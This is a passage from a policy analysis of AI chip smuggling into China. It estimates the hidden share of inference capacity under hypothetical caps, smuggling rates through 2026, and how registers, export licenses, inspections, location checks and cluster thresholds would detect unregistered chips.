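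All these ratios are for the end of 2025, and the developers have since grown. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power that year. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, and the chips smuggled through 2025 would equal 9 percent of its fleet, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Smuggling in 2026 would raise that figure, but the smuggled stock would also have to quadruple to keep it at 38 percent.

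### What an inference cap would permit

A cap would change the comparison by limiting the legal capacity. Let C be the capacity the cap permits, U the smuggled stock and u the fraction of it that is usable for inference. If permitted users run all of C, the hidden share of total inference is

share = uU / (C + uU)

With U = 660,000 and u = 0.5, the hidden capacity is 330,000 H100e. The hidden share would be 330,000 / 10,330,000, or about 3 percent, under a cap of 10 million, and 330,000 / 1,330,000, or about 25 percent, under a cap of 1 million.

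| Permitted capacity (C) | Low: 290,000 smuggled | Middle: 660,000 smuggled | High: 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100e | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| 3 million H100e | 4.6% | 9.9% | 21% |
| 1 million H100e | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| 300,000 H100e | 33% | 52% | 73% |

The caps in the table are illustrative. If inference used two-thirds of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or about 10.7 million, a cap of 10 million would have kept inference capacity close to its existing level. A cap of 1 million would have left the whole world with slightly more inference capacity than OpenAI alone had.

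Tightening the cap raises the share of inference that smuggled chips could supply, because it reduces only the compliant capacity. While the cap C is much larger than the hidden capacity uU, halving C almost doubles the hidden share. For example, cutting the cap from 10 million to 5 million raises the middle estimate from 3.2 to 6.2 percent. When C equals uU, half of all inference is hidden.

The formula also works in reverse. If a government will tolerate a hidden share s, the tightest cap it can set without finding more of the chips is

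C = uU × (1 − s) / s

A hidden share of 10 percent corresponds to a cap of nine times the hidden capacity, or about 3 million H100e in the middle case. The low and high estimates give caps of 1.3 million and 7.2 million, so a government that didn't know how many chips had been smuggled couldn't know how strict its cap could be. The usable fraction, u, adds more uncertainty. Under a cap of 1 million H100e, raising u from 0.14 to 0.80 raises the middle estimate of the hidden share from 8 to 35 percent.

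A cap can succeed even when the hidden share is high. Suppose a government reduces legal inference from 10 million to 1 million H100e while 330,000 stay hidden. Total inference falls from 10.33 million to 1.33 million, a cut of 87 percent instead of 90. Smuggled chips therefore undo very little of the reduction if the aim is to lower the world's total inference, but they are a bigger problem if the aim is to prevent anyone from getting ahead. If five developers split the permitted million equally, each would have 200,000 H100e, less than a single hidden operator with all 330,000.

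The formula assumes the cap covers every legal chip in the world. If the United States capped only American companies and their customers, China's legal chips would be outside the cap too. If half of the 1.36 million H100e that ChinaTalk gives for China's legal chips is usable for inference, those chips alone would supply 41 percent of the combined capacity under an American cap of 1 million H100e. Smuggled chips would raise China's share to 50 percent. Smuggling therefore matters most under a cap that China has also agreed to, because China's legal chips would then be on the register.

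### What the hidden chips could run

The best open-weight models, which any hidden operator could run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, by Epoch AI's general measure. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models.

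A hidden operator with 38 percent of OpenAI's inference capacity could run roughly 38 percent as many copies of a model with similar compute needs, but each copy would be less capable. How much research the operator would lose depends on the task. If the newer model can finish a piece of research that the older one cannot, extra copies of the older model may not help. For routine coding or repeated experiments, extra copies could make up for much of the difference in capability.

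A cap might also shrink the lag by slowing the leading developers, unless the developers of open-weight models were slowed just as much. A Chinese developer with smuggled chips could also run its own unpublished models, and a stolen copy of a closed model would remove the lag entirely.

### Could anyone use the total?

These shares count all the smuggled chips together, but the chips may belong to thousands of companies, universities and data center operators. If each owner had 250 chips, about the size of the orders one vendor described, a developer who wanted 50,000 would need 200 owners to cooperate. Comparing the whole smuggled stock with OpenAI, which controls its own capacity, could therefore exaggerate what any hidden developer could do.

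Some of the alleged shipments were much larger. The servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case amounted to about 106,000 H100e, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If a single buyer received all of them and used half for inference, it would have 53,000 H100e for inference, or 6 percent of OpenAI's inference capacity at the end of 2025. If the buyer also received Megaspeed's missing chips and used both lots entirely for inference, it would have 126,000 H100e, or 14 percent. No public evidence shows that the same buyer received both lots, and Megaspeed's chips may never have gone to China.

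Copies of a model can run in separate buildings, so a developer can also rent chips from many owners instead of buying them. In April 2026, an eight-chip B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, renting 330,000 H100e would have cost up to $5.6 billion a year, roughly a third of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025.

Few Chinese developers could pay that from their AI business. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A large parent company could afford more. Alibaba's subsidiary, for example, paid Megaspeed a deposit of $2.12 billion. But anyone trying to rent most of the stock would have to outbid its present users, which would raise rents.

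The Chinese government could concentrate the chips more easily than a company. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, already decides on each purchase of H200s. It could order data centers to give priority to a chosen developer, although it would first have to find the smuggled chips and take them from other Chinese companies.

Scattered ownership doesn't change the shares in the table above under a cap on all inference, because a thousand small operators with 330 H100e each exceed the limit by as much as one operator with 330,000. It does matter for AI research, which depends on how much of the capacity a capable developer can direct. If a developer could direct a fifth of the 330,000 H100e, it would have 66,000, or about 8 percent of OpenAI's inference capacity at the end of 2025. If a cap allowed 1 million H100e for AI research and no other hidden operator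 did any, the 66,000 would be about 6 percent of the total used for research.

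## How fast smuggled capacity arrives and grows

Most of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 arrived that year. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e arrived in 2025, three times the 159,000 that arrived in 2024. That is 40,000 a month. If a government announced an inference cap, this rate would determine how much hidden capacity buyers could add before the cap took effect and how quickly the hidden share would rise afterward.

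### Monthly rates

Better chips explain slightly more of the tripling than additional chips do. Between 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the average chip's computing power rose by a factor of 1.8 as B200s joined the H100s. The flow in H100e can therefore jump when Nvidia releases a new generation, even if the number of chips smuggled doesn't increase.

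The rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for 2025 works out to 16,000 to 107,000 H100e a month. If the errors for the two years were independent, the growth factor could range from 0.8 to about 12. The estimates for both years depend on similar guesses about undetected smuggling, so the real range is narrower, and smuggling probably increased.

Epoch AI also divides its 2024 figure into quarters, which implies a rise from about 10,000 H100e a month at the start of the year to about 17,000 at the end. It assumed that smuggling grew along with the supply of chips, so it based the quarterly split on Nvidia's H100 production, delayed by one quarter, rather than on observed smuggling.

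The Financial Times' investigation gives a much lower rate for part of 2025. The sales it reported over three months come to about 44,000 H100e, or 15,000 a month, compared with Epoch AI's average of 40,000 a month. But the newspaper counted only sales supported by contracts and informed people, and aggregoctt's repost of the article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, mentions distributors in only three provinces. Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole country, including sellers no reporter found and companies that arranged their own imports. It also uses the newspaper's findings as an input, so its total of 480,000 H100e already includes the 44,000.

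| Evidence | Period | H100e | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | 2024 | 159,000 | 13,000 |
| Epoch AI's model | 2025 | 480,000 | 40,000 |
| Sales found by the Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | 44,000 | 15,000 |
| Alleged Super Micro deliveries | About three weeks, April–May 2025 | 29,000 | About 40,000 at that pace |
| Trade gap between Malaysia and China | 2024–2025 | 180,000 | 7,500 |

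The trade gap in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is a partial measure because it covers only one route. The flow can also be uneven. If the alleged Super Micro deliveries took place, then for about three weeks a single pass-through company matched Epoch AI's average rate for the entire trade.

### From a chip's release to its arrival in China

Nvidia's newest chips now reach China within months of their release. Epoch AI dates the first B200 sales to the last quarter of 2024, and the Super Micro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April 2025, four to six months later.

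The B300's starting date is less clear. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the chip in September 2025, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Epoch AI's data already includes 215,000 B300s in the second quarter of that year. That may be too early, because Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over calendar quarters, as *AI Chip Sales* explains. Chinese dealers were quoting prices for B300 servers by late 2025, one to three months after Reuters' date and up to eight months after Epoch AI's.

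A dealer who quoted a price may not have had a server to deliver, since some sellers advertised B300s before the chip's release. The earliest dated B300 shipments in the court cases took place in January 2026, in the Keelung case, four months after Reuters' date.

The only well-documented GB300 example is the rack in Shanghai. Gigabyte shipped it in late 2025 and Bloomberg reported on it in November 2026, so it arrived in less than a year. Public accounts don't include a more precise transit time.

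Large-scale smuggling of the H100 took much longer to begin. Nvidia sold the first H100s in the third quarter of 2022, and Gregory Allen's industry sources dated large smuggling operations to early 2024, about a year and a half later. Grunewald and Aird expected only hundreds of controlled chips to enter China in 2023. Smugglers have since built up contacts and routes, which probably shortened the delay for the B200 and B300. But Chinese companies also had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100 while they could legally buy the H800, and they had no comparable legal alternative to the B200.

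### From order to operation

A customer's wait depends on whether the dealer already has the server. In July 2024, buyers could usually get chips within weeks. In December 2026, two resellers described waits of several weeks or longer, according to Freedom Bunker. That month, the best alternatives to the B300 that a Shenzhen reseller could offer were the H200, H100 and A100.

An order takes longer when someone first has to buy the chips abroad. If the hardware that agents stopped in Atlanta was the first installment of Hao Global's Lenovo order, it was in transit within about two months of being ordered. In the Keelung case, the first alleged shipments came four months after the site inspection. A new route may take even longer. The alleged Janford Realtor scheme began more than a year before its 400 A100s started leaving for China.

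None of these cases gives both the date a chip arrived in China and the date it started running. For AI chips in general, Epoch AI uses a lag of one quarter between sale and operation as a reference scenario. An eight-chip server that a dealer has already tested could start within days if the buyer has a rack and enough power, while a site for thousands of chips could easily need more than three months.

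Fast growth makes this delay more important. If 40,000 H100e arrive each month and take three months to install, 120,000 are waiting to be installed at any time. That would be 18 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025, close to the 19 percent lost under the middle assumptions about installation, power and cooling. With a six-month delay, 240,000 H100e would be waiting. These chips would keep coming online for months after a crackdown stopped all new arrivals.

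### The H20 restriction as evidence on demand

The US restriction on the H20 from April to July 2025 offers a rare chance to see how the gray market responds when a legal substitute disappears and then, at least officially, returns.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply after the H20 restriction and subsided when Nvidia announced that licenses would return. Few H20s arrived that summer, so buyers evidently reacted to the announcement itself, and some had probably decided to wait for a legal chip.

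Measured in H100e, the smuggled chips nearly made up for the fall in H20 sales, but they replaced far less of the lost inference capacity. H20 sales fell by about 17,000 H100e a month between the first and third quarters, and the Financial Times found smuggled sales of 15,000 H100e a month. The $1 billion of sales it reported covered about 24,000 chips, while H20 sales fell by 345,000 chips a quarter. Even if every B200 produced text ten times as fast as an H20, the smuggled chips would have replaced less than half of the lost inference capacity.

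The surge in smuggling may also have had another cause. B200s became available to smugglers in the same month the H20 disappeared, so sales might have risen without any restriction. The alleged Super Micro deliveries began in late April, and large orders usually take months to fill, so the buyers had probably placed many of those orders before the restriction. The size of the increase is also unknown, because the Financial Times' total has no matching count for the three months before April. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 can't be used to estimate it, because the model assumes each dealer could have sold more during the restriction.

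Demand after July is even harder to interpret because China limited H20 imports. According to TechSpot, Beijing urged companies to avoid the chip. If smuggled chips were mainly a substitute for the H20, demand for them should have recovered once buyers realized that legal sales weren't resuming, but Epoch AI considers it unclear whether it did. Beijing's pressure may have sent companies to the gray market for chips they could no longer import openly, or made them wary of buying anything from Nvidia.

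A promise of legal chips calmed the market in July 2025, but when Washington allowed H200 exports from January 2026, buyers waited for months and then bid for smuggled chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, according to IFP, but none had shipped by April. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, listed the uncertainty over the H200 among the reasons B300 prices were rising. The crackdown on smuggling also raised prices, so the two effects are hard to separate.

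Together the episodes suggest that legal supply reduces smuggling only while buyers expect it to arrive. They also suggest that weak demand did not limit smuggling. Two million H200s would have more than four times the computing power that Epoch AI believes smugglers delivered in all of 2025.

### Keeping pace with the world

The stock of smuggled chips can grow while its share of the world's computing power falls. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing power had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

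If annual sales grow steadily at that rate, the total stock does too. Chip makers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 million would have been sold that year. Sales in 2026 would be 2.5 times as large, or 30 million, bringing the total to 50 million. An earlier trend from Epoch AI, 3.3 times a year since 2022, would bring the total to 66 million, but it includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also finds some evidence that growth has slowed further, though this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

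Smuggled chips made up 3.3 percent of the 20 million H100e, by Epoch AI's central estimate. To make up the same share of 50 million H100e, smugglers would have to bring in about 990,000 H100e in 2026, or 83,000 a month, which is twice the 2025 rate.

| Smuggled in 2026 | Smuggled stock at end of 2026 | Share of 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 660,000 | 1.3% |
| 50,000 H100e | 710,000 | 1.4% |
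| 240,000 H100e (half of 2025) | 900,000 | 1.8% |
| 480,000 H100e (same as 2025) | 1.14 million | 2.3% |
| 990,000 H100e (constant share) | 1.65 million | 3.3% |
| 1.44 million H100e (another tripling) | 2.1 million | 4.2% |

Smugglers' share of inference capacity could fall faster than their share of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, because the newest chips are disproportionately good at inference. If the world repeated that growth in 2026 and smugglers repeated their 2025 volume with no better chips, their share of inference capacity would drop from 3.3 to about 1.2 percent. It would fall less if they switched to B300s.

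### Was 2026 slower than 2025?

Prices suggest that smuggling chips was harder in 2026, and Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported a shortage as early as April. At the mid-2025 price of about $22,700 per H100e, the 480,000 H100e smuggled in 2025 would have cost roughly $11 billion. The same money would buy 220,000 H100e at the April 2026 price of B300s, and only 73,000 at the December price. Chinese companies may have spent more in 2026, but by December they would have had to spend almost seven times as much to keep buying at the 2025 rate.

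If only 20,000 B300s, or the equivalent in other chips, reached China in 2026, they would amount to 50,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e each, about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for 2025. A forecaster could have reached this number early in the year by expecting licensed H200s to meet most of the demand and prosecutors to keep closing smuggling routes.

The number also depends on whether another scheme as large as those alleged at Super Micro and Megaspeed was still running. Without these two, Epoch AI's method gives about 96,000 H100e over two years, or 48,000 a year. Forecasting 50,000 therefore means assuming that the very large schemes had ended and nobody had replaced them.

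A 90% fall still seems too steep, because smugglers would then have moved barely more in all of 2026 than the Financial Times found in three months of 2025. Ferreira also reports that B300 servers were still on offer in Shenzhen in November, though at a price few could pay. SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher. If its 1.5 gigawatts equal 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e and Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is right, at least 440,000 H100e arrived in 2026. However, the gap between the two estimates may instead reflect a disagreement about earlier years. A total between 50,000 and 480,000 H100e fits the price evidence best, but no public evidence narrows that range much.

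Low estimates of chip smuggling call for caution because an earlier forecast may have been far too low. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that if Chinese buyers tried to smuggle on a large scale, they could obtain 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI later estimated 280,000 chips for that year, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of its interval.

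Grunewald and Aird had expected about 1,500 chips from shell companies and about 14,000 from cloud fronts, the two routes that CNAS later modeled. Their overall estimate was lower than 14,000, partly because they felt that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. But a single scheme as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case can affect the total more than any assumption about the average smuggler.

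### Stockpiling before a cap

Buyers often hurry to beat a deadline. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, as companies bought AI hardware ahead of a planned US rule on worldwide chip exports. If the entire $1.47 billion increase had gone into AI servers at the Super Micro price, it would have bought about 83,000 H100e in one month. Much of it may have been for ordinary data centers, but the increase shows how fast the legal part of the supply chain can move.

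A Chinese buyer who wanted 100,000 H100e before a cap took effect would need 40,000 B300s, or 5,000 servers. Those chips would be only about 7 percent of the B300s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. New chips would still be hard to get quickly. IFP found that the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, had sold out their production through 2026. A pass-through company would have to wait as long as other buyers or pay more for earlier delivery.

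Used chips could be easier to find. Data centers had already installed many of the B300s that came up for sale outside China after the November 2026 rule, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted by Freedom Bunker. An inference cap could also bring used chips onto the market. Companies that could no longer run all their chips would have a reason to sell some, and smugglers would have more to buy just as unregistered chips became more valuable.

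The buyer would also need billions of dollars. At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 H100e would cost about $2.3 billion, roughly the size of the deposit that Alibaba's subsidiary paid to Megaspeed. At December 2026 prices, the same capacity would cost $15 billion, and such a large order would push prices higher.

Finding enough intermediaries may be the tightest limit. A typical dealer sells about 1,565 chips a year, going by the middle of Epoch AI's range, so delivering 40,000 B300s in six months would occupy about 50 such dealers full-time. Three dealers the size of Gate of the Era could do it, but they would have to turn away their other customers. Recruiting new dealers in a hurry raises the risk of meeting an undercover agent, and suppliers would presumably be more suspicious after a cap was announced.

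Power is less of an obstacle. Running 40,000 B300s would take about 96 megawatts, including cooling and the rest of the servers, and the buyer could spread that over 30 sites of about 3 megawatts each.

The time needed depends mostly on how much of the trade the buyer could take over. The next table counts only arrivals.

| Smuggling rate | 100,000 H100e with the whole trade | 100,000 H100e with a quarter of it |
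|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a year, the low case for 2026 | 24 months | 8 years |
| 13,000 a month, the 2024 average | 7.5 months | 2.5 years |
| 15,000 a month, sales found by the Financial Times | 7 months | 27 months |
| 40,000 a month, the 2025 average | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| 107,000 a month, upper end for 2025 | 1 month | 4 months |

A new order could add up to four months before the first delivery, and installation could add perhaps three more. If chips arrived at the average 2025 rate, a buyer who got a quarter of them would therefore have 100,000 H100e running after about 10 to 17 months. That buyer would mostly take chips that other Chinese customers would have bought. The total counted under a cap on all inference would rise only if the extra demand brought more chips into the country.

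Beijing could add capacity much faster than smugglers by releasing the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which equal 15 months of smuggling at the 2025 rate. But these chips have export licenses, so the US authorities know who bought them.

Smugglers can also bring in more chips between the announcement of a cap and the day it takes effect. If they brought in 40,000 H100e a month during six months' notice, they would add 240,000 H100e to the 660,000 already there. With half of the chips usable for inference, the hidden share under a cap of 1 million H100e would rise from 25 to 31 percent. If stockpiling doubled the monthly rate, the share would reach 36 percent by the day the cap took effect, assuming that buyers could install the last deliveries in time.

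## How much registers, licenses and location checks would find

An authority could build a register for an inference cap either by asking owners to declare their chips or by listing the serial number of every chip that leaves a factory and asking who holds it now. Smugglers don't declare their chips, so only the list of serial numbers would show that those chips were unaccounted for.

### Declared owners or serial numbers

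Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued only roughly 86,000 at its sites. If the company had declared only those 86,000, a register based on declarations would have looked complete. A register of serial numbers would have listed every imported chip, so Megaspeed would have had to explain the other 50,000.

The table applies both designs to other documented cases, on the assumption that the allegations are true.

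| Case | Register of declared owners | Register of serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company-1 claims servers that have already left for China | The same false entry, until someone checks the chips themselves |
| Hao Global | No entry, or a false one | Hao Global as the last known holder |
| Gong and Yuan | No entry | The straw purchasers as the last known holders, despite the new labels |
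| Keelung | Flying Tiger claims 130 servers in Taiwan | The same claim, with 74 servers missing at the next check |
| Shanghai rack | No entry | Gigabyte's Malaysian customer as the last known holder |

Investigators can use a chip's serial number to identify whom to question, but they would still have to find the chip. Serial numbers help only if someone regularly asks holders to prove that they still have their chips.

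Some honest owners would fail that test too, because they had scrapped a chip, sold it without telling anyone or made a clerical error. Suppose the register covered all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e were right. If honest owners couldn't account for 1 percent of their chips, about 850,000 H100e would be unaccounted for, and 77 percent of that total would be smuggled. At 5 percent, about 1.6 million would be unaccounted for, and the smuggled share would fall to 41 percent.

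A register of serial numbers could narrow the current range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, even if it didn't locate any smuggled chips. Even a rough total would help a government decide how strict a cap could be. Manufacturers could fill in past years from their own records, since Gigabyte took three days to match the Shanghai rack to its shipment.

The authority could also count missing chips against the cap of their last registered holder, so that the holder could no longer free up room by selling them. This would deter a cloud company that wants to stay in business, but it would do little to a shell company like Hao Global, which had virtually no assets and no inference of its own to lose.

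### Licenses before export

Most of the routes in the court cases began with an export that needed no license. BIS changed this on November 19, 2026, when its rule on remote access took effect. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS decides on license applications case by case and considers how well each country's own export controls work. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman.

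In six of the eight court cases, the chips went through Southeast Asia, and the rule would now require a license for that leg. In the license application, the exporter has to tell BIS the buyer, the quantity and the destination before the chips leave. The license requirement would have missed the other two cases. Gong's workers allegedly disguised the goods before export, and the buyer in the Keelung case claimed it would use the servers in Taiwan, which is not on the list.

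A license application also relies on the same documents that deceived sellers. A licensing officer who saw only those documents might have accepted Flying Tiger's price quotation too.

Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a license if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports must list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the date, according to National Law Review (2026). These reports are the closest thing to a register in the rule, but the required details don't include serial numbers.

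The exemption could attract smugglers, because several of the accused were already using American companies. A shell company in Texas could claim to be the end user of servers in Malaysia, and the exporter would then file a report instead of an application. BIS would at least learn the shell company's name within weeks.

The new rule first caused problems for legitimate customers. A cloud executive quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licenses. Licensing also does nothing about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to apply.

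### The control on remote access

The November rule also applies to data centers worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The same limit covers companies with a parent in China and those from Macau and several other countries. Data centers that provided such access before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

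The limit can also apply to several sites together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning separate sites networked into a single pool of computing power. Systems that only recommend products or content are excepted, but A&O Shearman notes that the exception doesn't cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

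This measure requires data centers to know how much computing power each customer has and who owns that customer, which an enforcer would also need to know under an inference cap. It is not itself an inference cap, because it doesn't distinguish between training and inference, and BIS can license amounts above the threshold. The required information could make rented chips much easier to count, but smuggled chips in China would remain as hidden as before.

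### Customer checks

Customer checks cover who a buyer is, who owns it and whether it has a real use for the chips. The new rule also requires exporters to find out how a foreign data center screens its own customers. Holland & Knight says that if the data center won't answer, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use, while A&O Shearman and National Law Review describe the refusal as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead.

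Nvidia had already tightened its own checks. In July 2026, it reportedly sent field inspectors to customers in Asia, phoned others to verify that their businesses were genuine, and then cut its list of authorized customers (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

*Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company has also warned cloud companies to limit Chinese clients to 49 percent. This is just under the 50 percent line in BIS's reading of its 2023 rules, but it doesn't ensure compliance with the new threshold of 12 million TPP. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, 49 percent would be 4,900 chips, more than six times that limit.

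Checks by sellers have a mixed record. They held up shipments at Super Micro until insiders allegedly intervened, and Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed apparently didn't stop other suppliers from selling to it. A check by one seller is therefore weak unless other sellers learn the result.

The work also slows honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a Malaysian office, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". No American seller is involved in resales inside China, and C4ADS found that universities there got restricted chips through companies without credentials.

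### Inspections

An inspector can confirm that a particular chip is at a particular site by reading the chip's identity electronically. Reading labels isn't enough, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed.

With a list of serial numbers, an inspector needs to check surprisingly few chips. If a share f of a company's chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

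P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At Megaspeed, 37 percent of the imported chips were missing from Nvidia's catalogue. An inspector who picked five serial numbers at random from the import list would have had a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 5 percent had been missing, the inspector would have needed to pick 45 serial numbers to have the same chance.

Inspectors have to use the sales records, rather than what the company shows them, to choose which chips to check. In November 2026, Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That could be true even if 50,000 chips were missing, because a count of deployed chips leaves out any that Megaspeed never deployed.

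Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill in Congress calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. A company that knows the inspection date can borrow hardware or move it between sites. Inspectors would need Beijing's consent to use any of these checks in China.

### Location checks by chip or software

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

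distance ≤ 100 km × t

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, that proves the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because networks add delays. A smuggler could fake a fast reply only by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another machine near the server.

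Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a free program that customers install on their own servers. Tom's Hardware earlier described Nvidia's tracking software as estimating location from network delays. Nvidia says in a technical post that the program also checks each chip's identity using digital certificates stored on the chip, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor H100s and H200s without this check and doesn't support A100s.

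Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about 140,000 of the 449,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were B200s or B300s. The other two-thirds were models whose identity the program can't confirm.

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to join its Fleet Intelligence program. The program covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, half a percent or less of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. Earlier in November, only Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status had to join, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia didn't automatically receive every customer's location data.

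The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed. It would probably not cover a server trader like Flying Tiger or a manufacturer that says it wants the chips for its own use. It also does not reach chips already in China, because the program works only if operators sign up, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* points out. Nvidia says its chips contain no tracking hardware.

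### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks or an alternative. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

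The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account.

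How much checks under the law would find depends on which ones the Commerce Department chooses. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits, certifications by American companies and server-based location checks, and allows other mechanisms. If the department required only certifications, the result would be close to a register of what companies declare.

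The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. In that time, another 480,000 H100e could enter China at the average smuggling rate of 2025, or 50,000 at the lowest rate discussed for 2026.

The requirement also applies only to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, and it wouldn't disable a chip that turned up in China. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the law can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. If a smuggled chip stopped responding to location checks, that would alert the authorities, but the chip would keep running models.

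### Power use and satellite images

A seller can expose a false end user before any chips ship by comparing the buyer's purchases with its power supply. This takes little work, since the seller only needs to ask for a power contract and calculate whether it covers the chips. The check might have exposed OBON, the alleged buyer in the Super Micro case. Engadget reports that US officials found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

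According to Tom's Hardware, a Malaysian landlord that ended its contract with Megaspeed in April 2026 reassigned 68.4 megawatts to another cloud provider. That could power about 49,000 H100s or 34,000 B200s, including cooling and the rest of the server. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported would need between 190 and 270 megawatts. Megaspeed had other sites, so the shortfall at this one doesn't prove diversion, but it would have given a seller a good reason to ask about the rest of the chips.

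Power use is much less helpful for finding chips that have already reached China. A satellite image can show a building, its cooling equipment and its substation, but not whether the chips inside came from Nvidia or Huawei, or whether someone smuggled them. A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about 1.1 megawatts, which is small for a data center. China's grid operators know how much power each site uses, so the Chinese government could use this method far more effectively than the U.S. government could.

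### How large a cluster has to be to count

An international limit on AI computing power would probably exempt small clusters, because inspecting every server would be impractical. The size threshold for that exemption would determine how much smuggled capacity stayed outside the limit even if enforcement were perfect.

No one knows how smuggled chips are divided into clusters, but the reported orders and planned sites mostly range from a few hundred chips to a few thousand. Suppose half of the smuggled computing power is in clusters of more than 1,000 H100e, and 90 percent is in clusters of 50 to 20,000 H100e. If the distribution is lognormal, 660,000 H100e would make up about 3,500 clusters.

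| Threshold | Clusters above it | Share of smuggled computing power above it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e (two standard servers) | 2,300 | 99% |
| 758 H100e (12 million TPP) | 165 | 56% |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 or 4 | 10% |

Only the 12 million TPP threshold comes from the US rule, and the others are illustrative. At that threshold, an enforcer would have to find only 165 clusters to account for more than half of the smuggled computing power, but 290,000 H100e would be exempt. With a threshold of 16 H100e, almost nothing would be exempt, but the enforcer would have to find 14 times as many clusters.

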